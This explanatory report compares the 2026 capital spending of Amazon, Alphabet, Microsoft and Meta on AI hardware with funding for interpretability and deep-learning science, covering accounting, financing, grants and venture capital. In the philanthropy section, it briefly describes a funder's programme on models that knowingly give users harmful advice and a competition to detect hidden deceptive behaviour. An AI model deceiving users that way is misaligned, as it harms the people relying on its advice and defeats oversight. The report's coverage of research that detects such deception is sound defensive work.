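# Spending on AI hardware and on research into how models work

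## What is being compared

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to the total of company forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, put its own commitments for the same year at over $1 billion in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That sum covers technical safety research, security and the recruitment of newcomers, so it includes much more than research into how AI models work inside.

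Spending on AI hardware pays for computers and the buildings that house them. Spending on research into how models work pays mostly for people and the computer time they use. Current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by feeding the network examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the output. A company can therefore own a model that works very well and still be unable to explain how it reaches a given answer.

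### Capital spending and running costs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last several years. Suppose a company buys a server for $300,000 and expects to use it for six years. It spends the cash immediately, but accountants spread the cost over the six years. This yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces profit by $50,000 a year.

Six years is a realistic useful life for servers and networking equipment. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet says it generally uses that figure, and gives its data centres useful lives of seven to 40 years. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking. If $100 is spent in those proportions and each cost is spread evenly over the asset's useful life, the equipment costs $10.83 a year and the buildings between 88 cents and $5, so a full year's charge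 against profit is roughly $12–16. The other $84 or more has been spent but not yet deducted from profit. This is how a company can report good profits while its free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capex, turns negative. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in that quarter, and the company named capex as the main cause.

A researcher's salary is an operating expense. A company that pays someone $300,000 this year to study neural networks subtracts the full amount from this year's profit, even if the findings stay useful for decades. American accounting rules require this for most research because nobody can be sure in advance that a project will produce anything of lasting value.

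National statisticians follow a different convention. The *Frascati Manual 2015* is the standard guide to research statistics, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It records that the international rules for national accounts now count research and development as capital investment, which adds to a country's stock of knowledge. So a salary that the company records as a running cost counts as investment in the national accounts.

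A year of capex and a year of salaries both measure cash spent. A comparison of charges against profit would use depreciation instead of capex. Hardware would then look a good deal smaller, because much of this year's depreciation comes from the smaller purchases of earlier years. The four companies' capex in 2026 is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

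The two sums also overlap a little, because researchers run their experiments on chips that their owners count as capital spending. When a team at Google studies a model on Google's own processors, Alphabet's capex already includes the hardware. When an independent group rents processors from Amazon, the rent is a running cost for the group, but Amazon's capex includes the processors.

### Interpretability and the science of deep learning

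Interpretability is research that explains a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memorandum *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* likens it to an MRI scan, which turns hidden processes into an image that a person can read. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and looks for the parts and steps that produce a behaviour.

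Research into how models work can examine, for example, how a model answers "the euro" when a user asks which currency people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model might identify France first and then its currency, or it might link the tower directly to the euro. To find out, a researcher can search the middle of the network for a pattern of activity that represents France, replace it with the pattern for Japan, and run the model again. If the answer changes to "the yen", the model very probably used the country as an intermediate step. If the answer stays the same, either the model linked the tower directly to the euro or the researcher picked the wrong pattern, and it takes more experiments to tell which.

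The science of deep learning starts earlier, with training. It uses theory and controlled experiments to study why neural networks learn what they do and how training choices shape them. One such choice is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. An engineer can cheaply find the best rate for a small network by trying many values, but each trial is very expensive for a network a hundred times as wide. A theory of how the best rate depends on width lets the engineer tune the small network and carry the setting over to the large one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count such transfers among the practical uses that theory has already begun to have.

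Classical learning theory gives clean guarantees for simple models, but large neural networks perform better on new data than those guarantees can explain. Researchers are working on this long-standing puzzle in several ways. They solve toy networks exactly, work out what happens as a network's width or depth goes to infinity, and look for behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They also look for simple empirical regularities such as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. Simon and colleagues want to combine this work into "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would predict coarse, average quantities and that experiments could refute. They are advocates for this theory, which is still a hope, though it has some early results. They concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of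 deep learning.

The same researchers compare their own subject to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They look for laws that hold for whole classes of networks and are willing to ignore what any one part does. Interpretability researchers dissect a particular model to learn what its parts are for.

The two literatures describe the obstacle differently. The Federation of American Scientists calls advanced AI systems "black boxes". Simon and colleagues argue, in effect, that the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value during training. Their description is more accurate, at least for researchers who have the model's weights. These researchers lack a way to reduce billions of measurements to something a person can follow. "Black box" does describe the situation of an outsider who can only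 send questions to a company's model.

Research on model mechanisms consists of interpretability and the science of deep learning. It overlaps with AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI, but each includes work that the other does not. The Federation of American Scientists classes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety, and adds that a safety strategy also needs evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and control measures (safeguards around a model that its developers do not fully trust). A tester who tries to provoke dangerous behaviour, for example, does safety research without examining the model's internals. Simon and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a theory of deep learning, which are scientific curiosity, better engineering and safety. Safety budgets may therefore leave out some research on mechanisms, such as theoretical work on learning rates.

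Applied work that raises benchmark scores is another separate category. A team might train forty small models on forty mixtures of data and keep the mixture with the best test results. It would learn what works without needing to know why. If the team instead set out to predict the score from the mixture, wrote down a rule, and tested it on a forty-first mixture, it would be doing science of deep learning. The computers would run much the same jobs at about the same cost. The two projects differ in what the team wants to find out, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the invoices alone.

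### Which of this is basic research

The OECD defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge but has a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more, to make or improve a product or process.

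The OECD uses polymers to illustrate the difference between basic research, applied research and experimental development. Studying a class of chemical reactions under various conditions is basic research. Optimising one of those reactions to make a plastic with given properties is applied research. Scaling up the optimised process and evaluating ways of making the product are experimental development. The same distinctions apply quite well to neural networks, which the OECD's manual does not discuss. Studying how networks of different widths learn is basic research, and trying to find the best settings for one family of models is applied research. Building next year's commercial model is experimental development to the extent that the work is still uncertain and yields new knowledge.

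By this test most of the science of deep learning is basic research. Interpretability is harder to place because many of its practitioners want to make AI safe. The OECD classes such work as "oriented" basic research when the people who do it expect a broad base of knowledge that will help with recognised problems, present or future. It calls basic research "pure" when they seek no economic or social benefit and make no effort to apply the results. A project on how language models represent facts in general is oriented basic research if the researchers hope it will one day help to detect false statements, while a project to find and delete one memorised secret from one model is applied research.

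For borderline projects, the OECD suggests asking how soon the results are likely to be used and how wide the range of possible uses is. The more distant and varied the uses, the more likely the project is to be basic research. The OECD also recommends that statisticians classify project by project, since the same staff in the same unit may do all three kinds of work. An AI company's interpretability team may spend the spring studying how models store facts and the summer working on a monitor for a product about to ship, so counting the team's members would not show how much basic research the company does. The OECD expects some businesses to do basic research even when they foresee no commercial use in the short term, so a company's project can still count as basic research.

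### Two senses of concentration

People who complain that AI money is concentrated can mean that nearly all of it goes to chips and data centres, and very little to research into how models work. Or they can mean that the money has gathered in a few firms, whose managers decide for everyone else.

The concentration of ownership and the mix of assets can change independently. If a regulator split each of the four companies into ten, and all forty successors kept buying chips at the old rate, ownership would be far less concentrated but the mix of assets would stay the same. If the four original companies instead gave a tenth of their capex to research on model mechanisms, the mix of assets would change greatly while the same four boards kept control.

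A few companies currently account for most AI hardware spending. Amazon alone accounts for about 30% of the total planned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Oracle, which comes fifth in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, expects to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, well below the lowest of the four. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is also concentrated. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists about a dozen funders. Its compiler expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion in 2026, a little over half of the total, and the next largest funder to provide $350 million. The compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, but the gap is large enough that Coefficient Giving would still rank first even if the estimates were well off.

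The gap is between two kinds of assets, AI hardware and research into how models work. Who owns these assets is relevant to why the gap exists and who could close it, but spreading ownership more evenly would not by itself increase the number of interpretability researchers.

### Why the two sums do not line up

Totals for AI safety spending include work other than interpretability. Coefficient Giving's billion includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory with a strong record in AI control. Neither grant is specifically for interpretability, though some of the money may be spent on it. Counts also differ in what they include as safety. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million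 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while the *ai safety funder bulletin* gives a figure of about $400 million, based on public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Safety totals can also be too small, because they leave out deep learning theorists who are funded by university salaries and science grants. The billion is therefore neither an estimate of spending on research into model mechanisms nor a ceiling on it.

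Frontier laboratories, the companies or units of companies that train the most capable general models, employ interpretability researchers but do not publish what share of their spending goes to them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the American government to support interpretability with grants and tax credits, but acknowledges that this may first require a clearer picture of which companies do enough of it. It thinks that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release could help, but might not be enough to rank their efforts. Even if a laboratory published a budget, someone would have to decide how to price the chips that a team borrows for a week, and which parts of a project on "model behaviour" count as interpretability.

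The hardware total also needs careful interpretation, because most of the machines serve customers. Amazon told investors that the majority of its 2026 capital spending is for Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to others. Meta has no public cloud, but it uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements, and it also builds its own models. Some of the total is unrelated to AI, and IBTimes Australia, citing the New York Times, reports only that most of it is for AI. A data centre that answers users' questions is closer to a factory than to a laboratory, and few people would expect a manufacturer to spend as much on physics as on its factories.

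It would be fairer to compare spending on research into how models work with spending on research compute, the processing capacity that a laboratory uses for experiments, data generation and training. Capital expenditure figures do not separate research compute from other uses of the hardware. The same chip can serve users in the afternoon and run an experiment overnight, so even a complete list of a company's purchases would not show how much of the hardware was used for research of any kind.

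## Capital spending on data centres and chips

### The four largest spenders

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets. Fitzgerald calculates that this is 84% of their capital spending for all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. The table shows each company's growth since 2025, in billions of dollars. The shares use the midpoint of each company's forecast and add up to just under 100% because of rounding.

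| Company | 2025 | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Share of 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 36 | 78.7 | 220 | 30% |
| Alphabet | 91–93 | 24 | 51.4 | 195–205 | 27% |
| Microsoft | – | 34.9 | 45.2 | 170 | 23% |
| Meta | 70–72 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 135–145 | 19% |
| All four | – | 114 | 210 | 720–740 | |

The plans are the companies' own forecasts from October 2026. Amazon's 2025 figure is its actual spending, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta are forecasts from October 2025, reported by Quartz and in Banker.bg's *Meta отчете високи тримесечни резултати и нови AI възможности* (2025). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the two quarters are a better guide to its growth.

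Microsoft's spending grew by only 30% between those quarters, partly because of an accounting change. In July it began to spread long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the capex it reports each year. The change cut its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although the company said its spending plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026). In October Microsoft lowered the forecast again, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, which postponed spending.

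Published totals for the same quarter differ too. The Financial Times counted $207 billion, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, while Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, for which sources give three figures. Amazon paid $77.3 billion for property and equipment, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). The Financial Times figure of $75.8 billion appears to subtract money Amazon got back from equipment sales and incentives. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion adds finance leases, which are rental contracts so close to purchases that accountants list the rented building or machine among the company's own assets.

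Both totals include Microsoft's finance leases. Without them, Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), and the four companies together spent about $201 billion.

The companies may well miss their forecasts for the year. Fitzgerald's running totals imply that Amazon had spent about $180 billion by the end of September. That would leave $40 billion of its forecast for the last quarter, about half of what it spent in the third, so either Amazon paid for a lot of equipment early or it will exceed its forecast. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter to reach its forecast range, and the most it has spent in a quarter so far is $51.4 billion.

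### What the money buys

Alphabet puts 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35% into buildings. If all four companies divided their money this way, about $475 billion of this year's total would go to servers and networking and about $255 billion to buildings. This estimate is rough because the companies spend on different things. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, also pays for warehouse robots and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's capex in the third quarter, or about 65%.

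None of the four companies publishes an exact figure for AI spending, but an estimate is possible. If Amazon's cloud division takes 65% of its capex all year, the other 35% comes to about $77 billion, and removing it leaves about $650 billion for the four companies. This is an upper estimate of AI spending because it treats every server in their data centres as an AI server. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts that AI servers will make up about 81% of the value of all servers in 2027, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Applying that share to the $650 billion gives about $530 billion. The worldwide share is lower in 2026 than it will be in 2027, but these companies probably buy more AI servers than the average customer, so the two errors partly cancel.

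AI probably accounts for closer to three-quarters of the four companies' capex than nine-tenths, judging by a forecast from the research firm Gartner. It expects worldwide spending on AI-optimised servers to reach $527.6 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. If the four companies spent their entire $475 billion server and networking budget on these machines, all other buyers would account for only about $50 billion. That is hard to believe, because Oracle, SpaceX and the large Chinese companies are all building AI data centres.

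Higher prices explain part of the growth in spending. Amazon raised its forecast for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the cost of memory chips. That $20 billion increase is about twenty times what Coefficient Giving has committed to AI safety and related work for the year. TrendForce has also raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027, from 50% to 60%, citing more expensive servers, shortages of parts and suppliers who now demand payment in advance. Because prices are rising, a 60% increase in spending will buy less than 60% more computing power.

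### How the companies pay

The companies fund capital spending first with cash from their existing businesses. The table shows this operating cash flow, cash capex and the remaining free cash flow for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
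| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| All four | 175.5 | 201.5 | −26.1 |

Operating cash covered about 87% of the quarter's capex. Amazon's shortfall was by far the largest, and it has lasted for more than one quarter. Amazon (2026) reports that its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and attributes the extra purchases primarily to AI. Meta's shortfall was small (Meta, 2026), but it was the company's first since it went public in 2012, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet's figure includes a one-off payment of $5.2 billion for a European Commission fine (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*, 2026). Without the fine, Alphabet would still have been $3.9 billion short. The four companies together still had $62 billion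 of free cash flow over the past twelve months, 70% less than in the twelve months before.

The companies sell bonds to cover shortfalls and prepare for larger bills. The ratings agency Fitch counts about $277 billion of bonds sold by the four and Oracle in 2026 up to 11 November, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The same five companies sold about $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Fitch puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at $772 billion, so the 2026 bonds equal about 36% of it.

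They also sell shares. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, more than four times its cash shortfall. It had already raised $49.6 billion from shares in June, according to iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*. It ended September with $265 billion in cash and securities, so it can hardly have needed all this money at once. Meta is creating non-voting shares, partly to raise capital, which will let its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, keep control while the company sells more stock. It also plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from three of its suppliers, the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. On 1 December Amazon announced a $13 billion convertible bond, which lenders can exchange for shares, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026).

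Leases let a company use a data centre that someone else has paid to build. Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that have yet to start. Alphabet reports $152 billion of leases and other obligations of this kind. It also reports $924 billion of purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy equipment, capacity and energy in later years. These commitments are more than four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026.

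These commitments mostly appear in capex later, if at all. If Alphabet signs a contract this year for $10 billion of servers to be delivered and paid for in 2028, it adds $10 billion to its purchase commitments now and $10 billion to its capex in 2028. Adding the commitments to several years of forecast capex would count the same servers twice. Some of the $924 billion will never become capex, because it pays for electricity and for chips that Alphabet will sell to other companies.

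The ratings agency Moody's calculated that the four companies and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments that its debt measure mostly leaves out, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). About $1 trillion of those commitments were data-centre leases that had not begun. Much of the companies' spending over the next few years is therefore already under contract, so they could not quickly move it to research.

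In a joint venture, a company shares the cost of a project with outside investors. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has promised 20% of that, or about $8.2 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The other $32.8 billion comes from its partners and their lenders and does not count as Meta's capex. Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's reported capex will include even its own 20%.

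### Spending outside the four

Oracle plans $90–95 billion of capital spending in its current fiscal year, which may be close to its limit. The company expects this spending to peak this fiscal year and next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

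SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also builds AI models and data centres. Finance.ua reports that it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, and that the 2027 money will go to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. The 2027 figure would be more than Amazon plans to spend this year. The plan may be hard to finance because SpaceX's shares have struggled since they began trading in June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

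OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI laboratories, rent computing power from the larger companies. Amazon lists OpenAI among the customers that signed new agreements with its cloud division, and TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has committed to using up to a million of Google's AI chips. Such commitments help explain why the cloud companies build so much, but adding them to capex would count the same machines twice.

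Smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers pay much more to borrow. Developers and newer cloud firms have raised about $37 billion this year, compared with $8.6 billion in 2025, from high-yield bonds, which companies with weaker credit sell at higher interest rates. *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* puts the average yield on these bonds at nearly 10%. Large companies such as Amazon and Meta rent or back many of the projects, so part of this borrowing pays for hardware that the four companies will use.

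The best available figure for China is part of a wider total. TrendForce expects nine companies to spend over $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five are American (the four and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). Subtracting Fitch's $772 billion for the American companies leaves about $185 billion for the Chinese ones, while subtracting the American companies' own forecasts leaves about $135 billion. Neither result is reliable, since the forecasters may define capex differently, but both suggest that the four Chinese companies together spend less than Amazon.

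### Investors' reaction and forecasts for 2027

The four companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, in a day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell by roughly 7% after it reported, while Microsoft's rose.

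Factors other than capex probably contributed to these falls. Alphabet's search business grew more slowly than analysts had expected, and the company booked an $8.7 billion loss on its investments, including its stake in SpaceX. Amazon's advertising sales and profit forecast also disappointed investors. But Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow and the only one whose shares rose, which suggests that investors also care how companies pay for their data centres.

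Lenders charge some companies building AI data centres much more than others. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays above a safe benchmark, usually government debt. Over three months the typical spread on Oracle's bonds widened by 1.78 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points for the four larger companies, according to CNA's *Analysis:AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Some bonds from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, now yield around 17.5%. Even Meta's spreads have risen. A 30-year bond it sold in November had a spread of 2.2 points, about 0.9 points more than a comparable bond in April, which adds about $9 million a year in interest for every billion dollars borrowed.

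The companies have not announced cuts in response. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet expects capex to rise "significantly" and will give details with its next results. Meta is still working on its budget but expects to keep "investing aggressively". Outside forecasters have been more willing to give numbers, and most expect more than $1 trillion.

The investor Dan Ives expects this from the four companies alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in (LaC News24, 2026). S&P Global Ratings has a higher figure for a group that includes SpaceX (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Morgan Stanley's estimate is the highest,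 and *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026) notes that it does not yet include leased facilities.

| Forecaster | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Ives | the four | – | over $1 trillion |
| Fitch (analysts' consensus) | the four and Oracle | $772 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Moody's | the four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | large cloud companies | – | up to $1.16 trillion |
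| S&P Global Ratings | the four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | the four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | over $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators | – | about $1.66 trillion |

Much of the disagreement comes from which companies each forecaster counts. For example, S&P's figure is about $300 billion higher than Moody's, and SpaceX's plan for 2027 would account for nearly all of that difference.

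Borrowing will probably grow as well. Fitch assumes the four companies and Oracle will finance 25% of their 2027 capex with debt, which would mean about $280 billion of additional bonds. Goldman Sachs assumes bonds will pay for 35%, about the same share as this year. JPMorgan expects AI-related companies with good credit to issue $450 billion of bonds worldwide, but calls its estimate "highly tentative".

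Ives thinks that capex growth will peak in 2027 and that the four companies' free cash flow will reach its lowest point in the first half of that year. His forecast should be treated with some caution, because in the same week, after the Democrats won the American midterm elections, he warned that political opposition could slow construction and that 10% of planned data centres might never be built.

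Moody's expects demand for computing power to hold up in 2027, but thinks American data centres will take longer to build and cost more than planned. Buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory chips that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres, so several American projects are trying to generate their own power.

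## Funding for research on model mechanisms outside the laboratories

Philanthropists, investors and governments probably spend $50–220 million a year on research into model mechanisms outside the frontier laboratories. The range is wide because few of these funders record this spending separately, so most of the estimate depends on guesses about what share of larger sums goes to it.

### Philanthropy

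Most of the philanthropic money comes from funders of AI safety research. The November 2026 edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin* lists thirteen of them. Its compiler expects them to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the $566 million they gave in 2025. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
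| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | technical safety, security, training newcomers |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | threats to humanity's survival |
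| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | academic research on trustworthy AI |
| Six other funders | 22 | 118 | mostly individuals and new organisations |
| All thirteen | 566 | 1,852 | |

These sums cover all of AI safety and still include some double counting. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the six other funders. The compiler thinks the overlap is too small to affect the overall conclusion. More importantly, several of the 2026 figures are targets. The $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the forecast in an earlier edition of the digest was $350 million.

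The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest large funder to assess. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants to protect society from harms that AI could cause. By 1 November it had not published the recipients. Model safety is one of the programme's four subjects, so some of the money may go to interpretability researchers, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

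Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is the only funder in the table with a known programme dedicated to interpretability. Its *AI Interpretability* focuses on deception, such as a model knowingly giving a user harmful advice. The foundation is also setting up a competition in which "blue teams" must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour that nobody has described to them in advance. Withholding the description makes the test harder, because researchers who already know what a model is hiding can easily persuade themselves that their tools have found it.

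Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability projects lasting one to three years in its 2026 call, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026). Ten two-year projects of average size would cost a little over $3 million a year. The call closed in May, and the foundation planned to choose the winners by the end of the summer, but it had announced none by 1 November.

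The Simons Foundation pays for university collaborations on the theory of deep learning. It supports them as basic science rather than as AI safety, so they do not appear in the table.

### Interpretability's share of the grants

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that runs from 2005 to June 2026, lists $764 million of individual grants and labels only $1.04 million of that as interpretability.

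That figure is much too low. Three grants from Open Philanthropy, the name Coefficient Giving used until November 2025, already exceed it:

- $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, for research, course materials and mentoring, according to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*
- $743,500 to Stanford University in April 2025 for research led by Christopher Potts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page
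- $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for David Bau's work on large language models, according to Open Philanthropy

Together they come to $2.04 million, almost twice the $1.04 million that the dataset records for the whole subject over two decades. The dataset also lists 657 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 alone, which suggests that its funding total is incomplete. If the entire $1.04 million had gone to those papers, that would be less than $1,600 per paper, or about a week of a researcher's pay. Laboratories, universities and other funders must have paid for most of this work.

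The undercount also weakens one of the dataset's main findings, that interpretability produces about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants. If the true sum of grants were ten times larger, most of that gap would disappear.

Large general grants are probably the main reason for the undercount. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, secured more than $30 million of commitments in 2025. Most of it came from a Coefficient Giving grant of $28.7 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records the grant as paying for more technical researchers, a fellowship programme and a governance team. FAR.AI has published work on interpretability, but also on how models withstand attacks. Someone who had to give the grant one label would probably choose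 a different one, and the interpretability research would not be counted. Labelling the grant as interpretability would raise the dataset's total to almost 29 times its present size.

Other grants are too small to affect any total, though they may matter a lot to the field. In July 2023 two donors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, an interpretability project, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. *Regranting in 2026* reports that the larger grant paid for six months of Bloom's research. He and Neuronpedia later collaborated on tools now widely used in mechanistic interpretability.

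An AI model assigns most of the subject labels in Trace, a grant database run by the funding platform Manifund, which warns that the labels may be inaccurate. Trace also contains rough guesses for funders that do not report their donations. Its estimate of the total given by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, is $47 million, but it lists individual grants for only 9% of that.

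A better method is to estimate interpretability's share of technical safety grants and apply it to the current total. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants by subject, based mostly on their titles. It counts $28 million for technical research, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field building and other approaches. If these six groups received equal amounts, interpretability would have received $1.5 million, about 5% of the technical total.

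Funding in 2024 was low for everything except evaluations. The same analysis projected $10.8 million of other technical grants for the full year, compared with $62.1 million in 2022. A $40 million call for proposals from Open Philanthropy suggests a higher share. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that the call covered five clusters of research, including model transparency. If the money were split evenly, model transparency would receive $8 million, or 20%.

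Only part of the $1.85 billion pays for technical research. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, half of its two-year commitment to Redwood Research and a third of its FAR.AI grant total about $205 million, a fifth of what it expects to give this year. Smaller technical grants must raise that share, so a third is plausible for the thirteen funders as a group, or about $620 million. Taking 5% and 20% of that gives $31 million and $123 million.

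The lower half of this range is more likely, because the large grants to Resolution and Redwood reduce interpretability's share. Coefficient Giving may also give less than the billion it expects to, since the 2026 grants it had made public by November totaled only a little over half that amount.

### Venture capital

Most of the known venture capital for interpretability has gone to Goodfire, a San Francisco company that has raised $207 million in three rounds. The first was a seed round of $7 million. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, the company raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million in a round led by B Capital, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its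 AI interpretability platform* (2026). If the valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, that round's investors bought 12% of the company.

The $150 million round was about two hundred times the size of the Stanford grant, but only part of it will pay for research. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes basic research on interpretability, work with customers, and a platform for shaping models and monitoring them in use. The company does not say how it will divide the money among them. Its business case depends on customers paying for better control over their models, so it has to employ product engineers as well as researchers.

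A start-up usually takes several years to spend the money it raises. If the $150 million lasts two to three years, Goodfire will spend $50–75 million a year. If between a third and two-thirds of that pays for research, the company adds roughly $17–50 million a year to outside spending on interpretability. This is a guess about a private company's budget, but research probably can't take the whole sum, because the company is also building a commercial platform.

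*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $268.5 million of venture capital for safety companies in five rounds. Only $50 million of this, or 19%, went to an interpretability company, Goodfire. The other four rounds went to companies that mainly sell security for AI systems. The count leaves out Goodfire's 2026 round, which alone would raise the total to $418.5 million and Goodfire's share to 48%.

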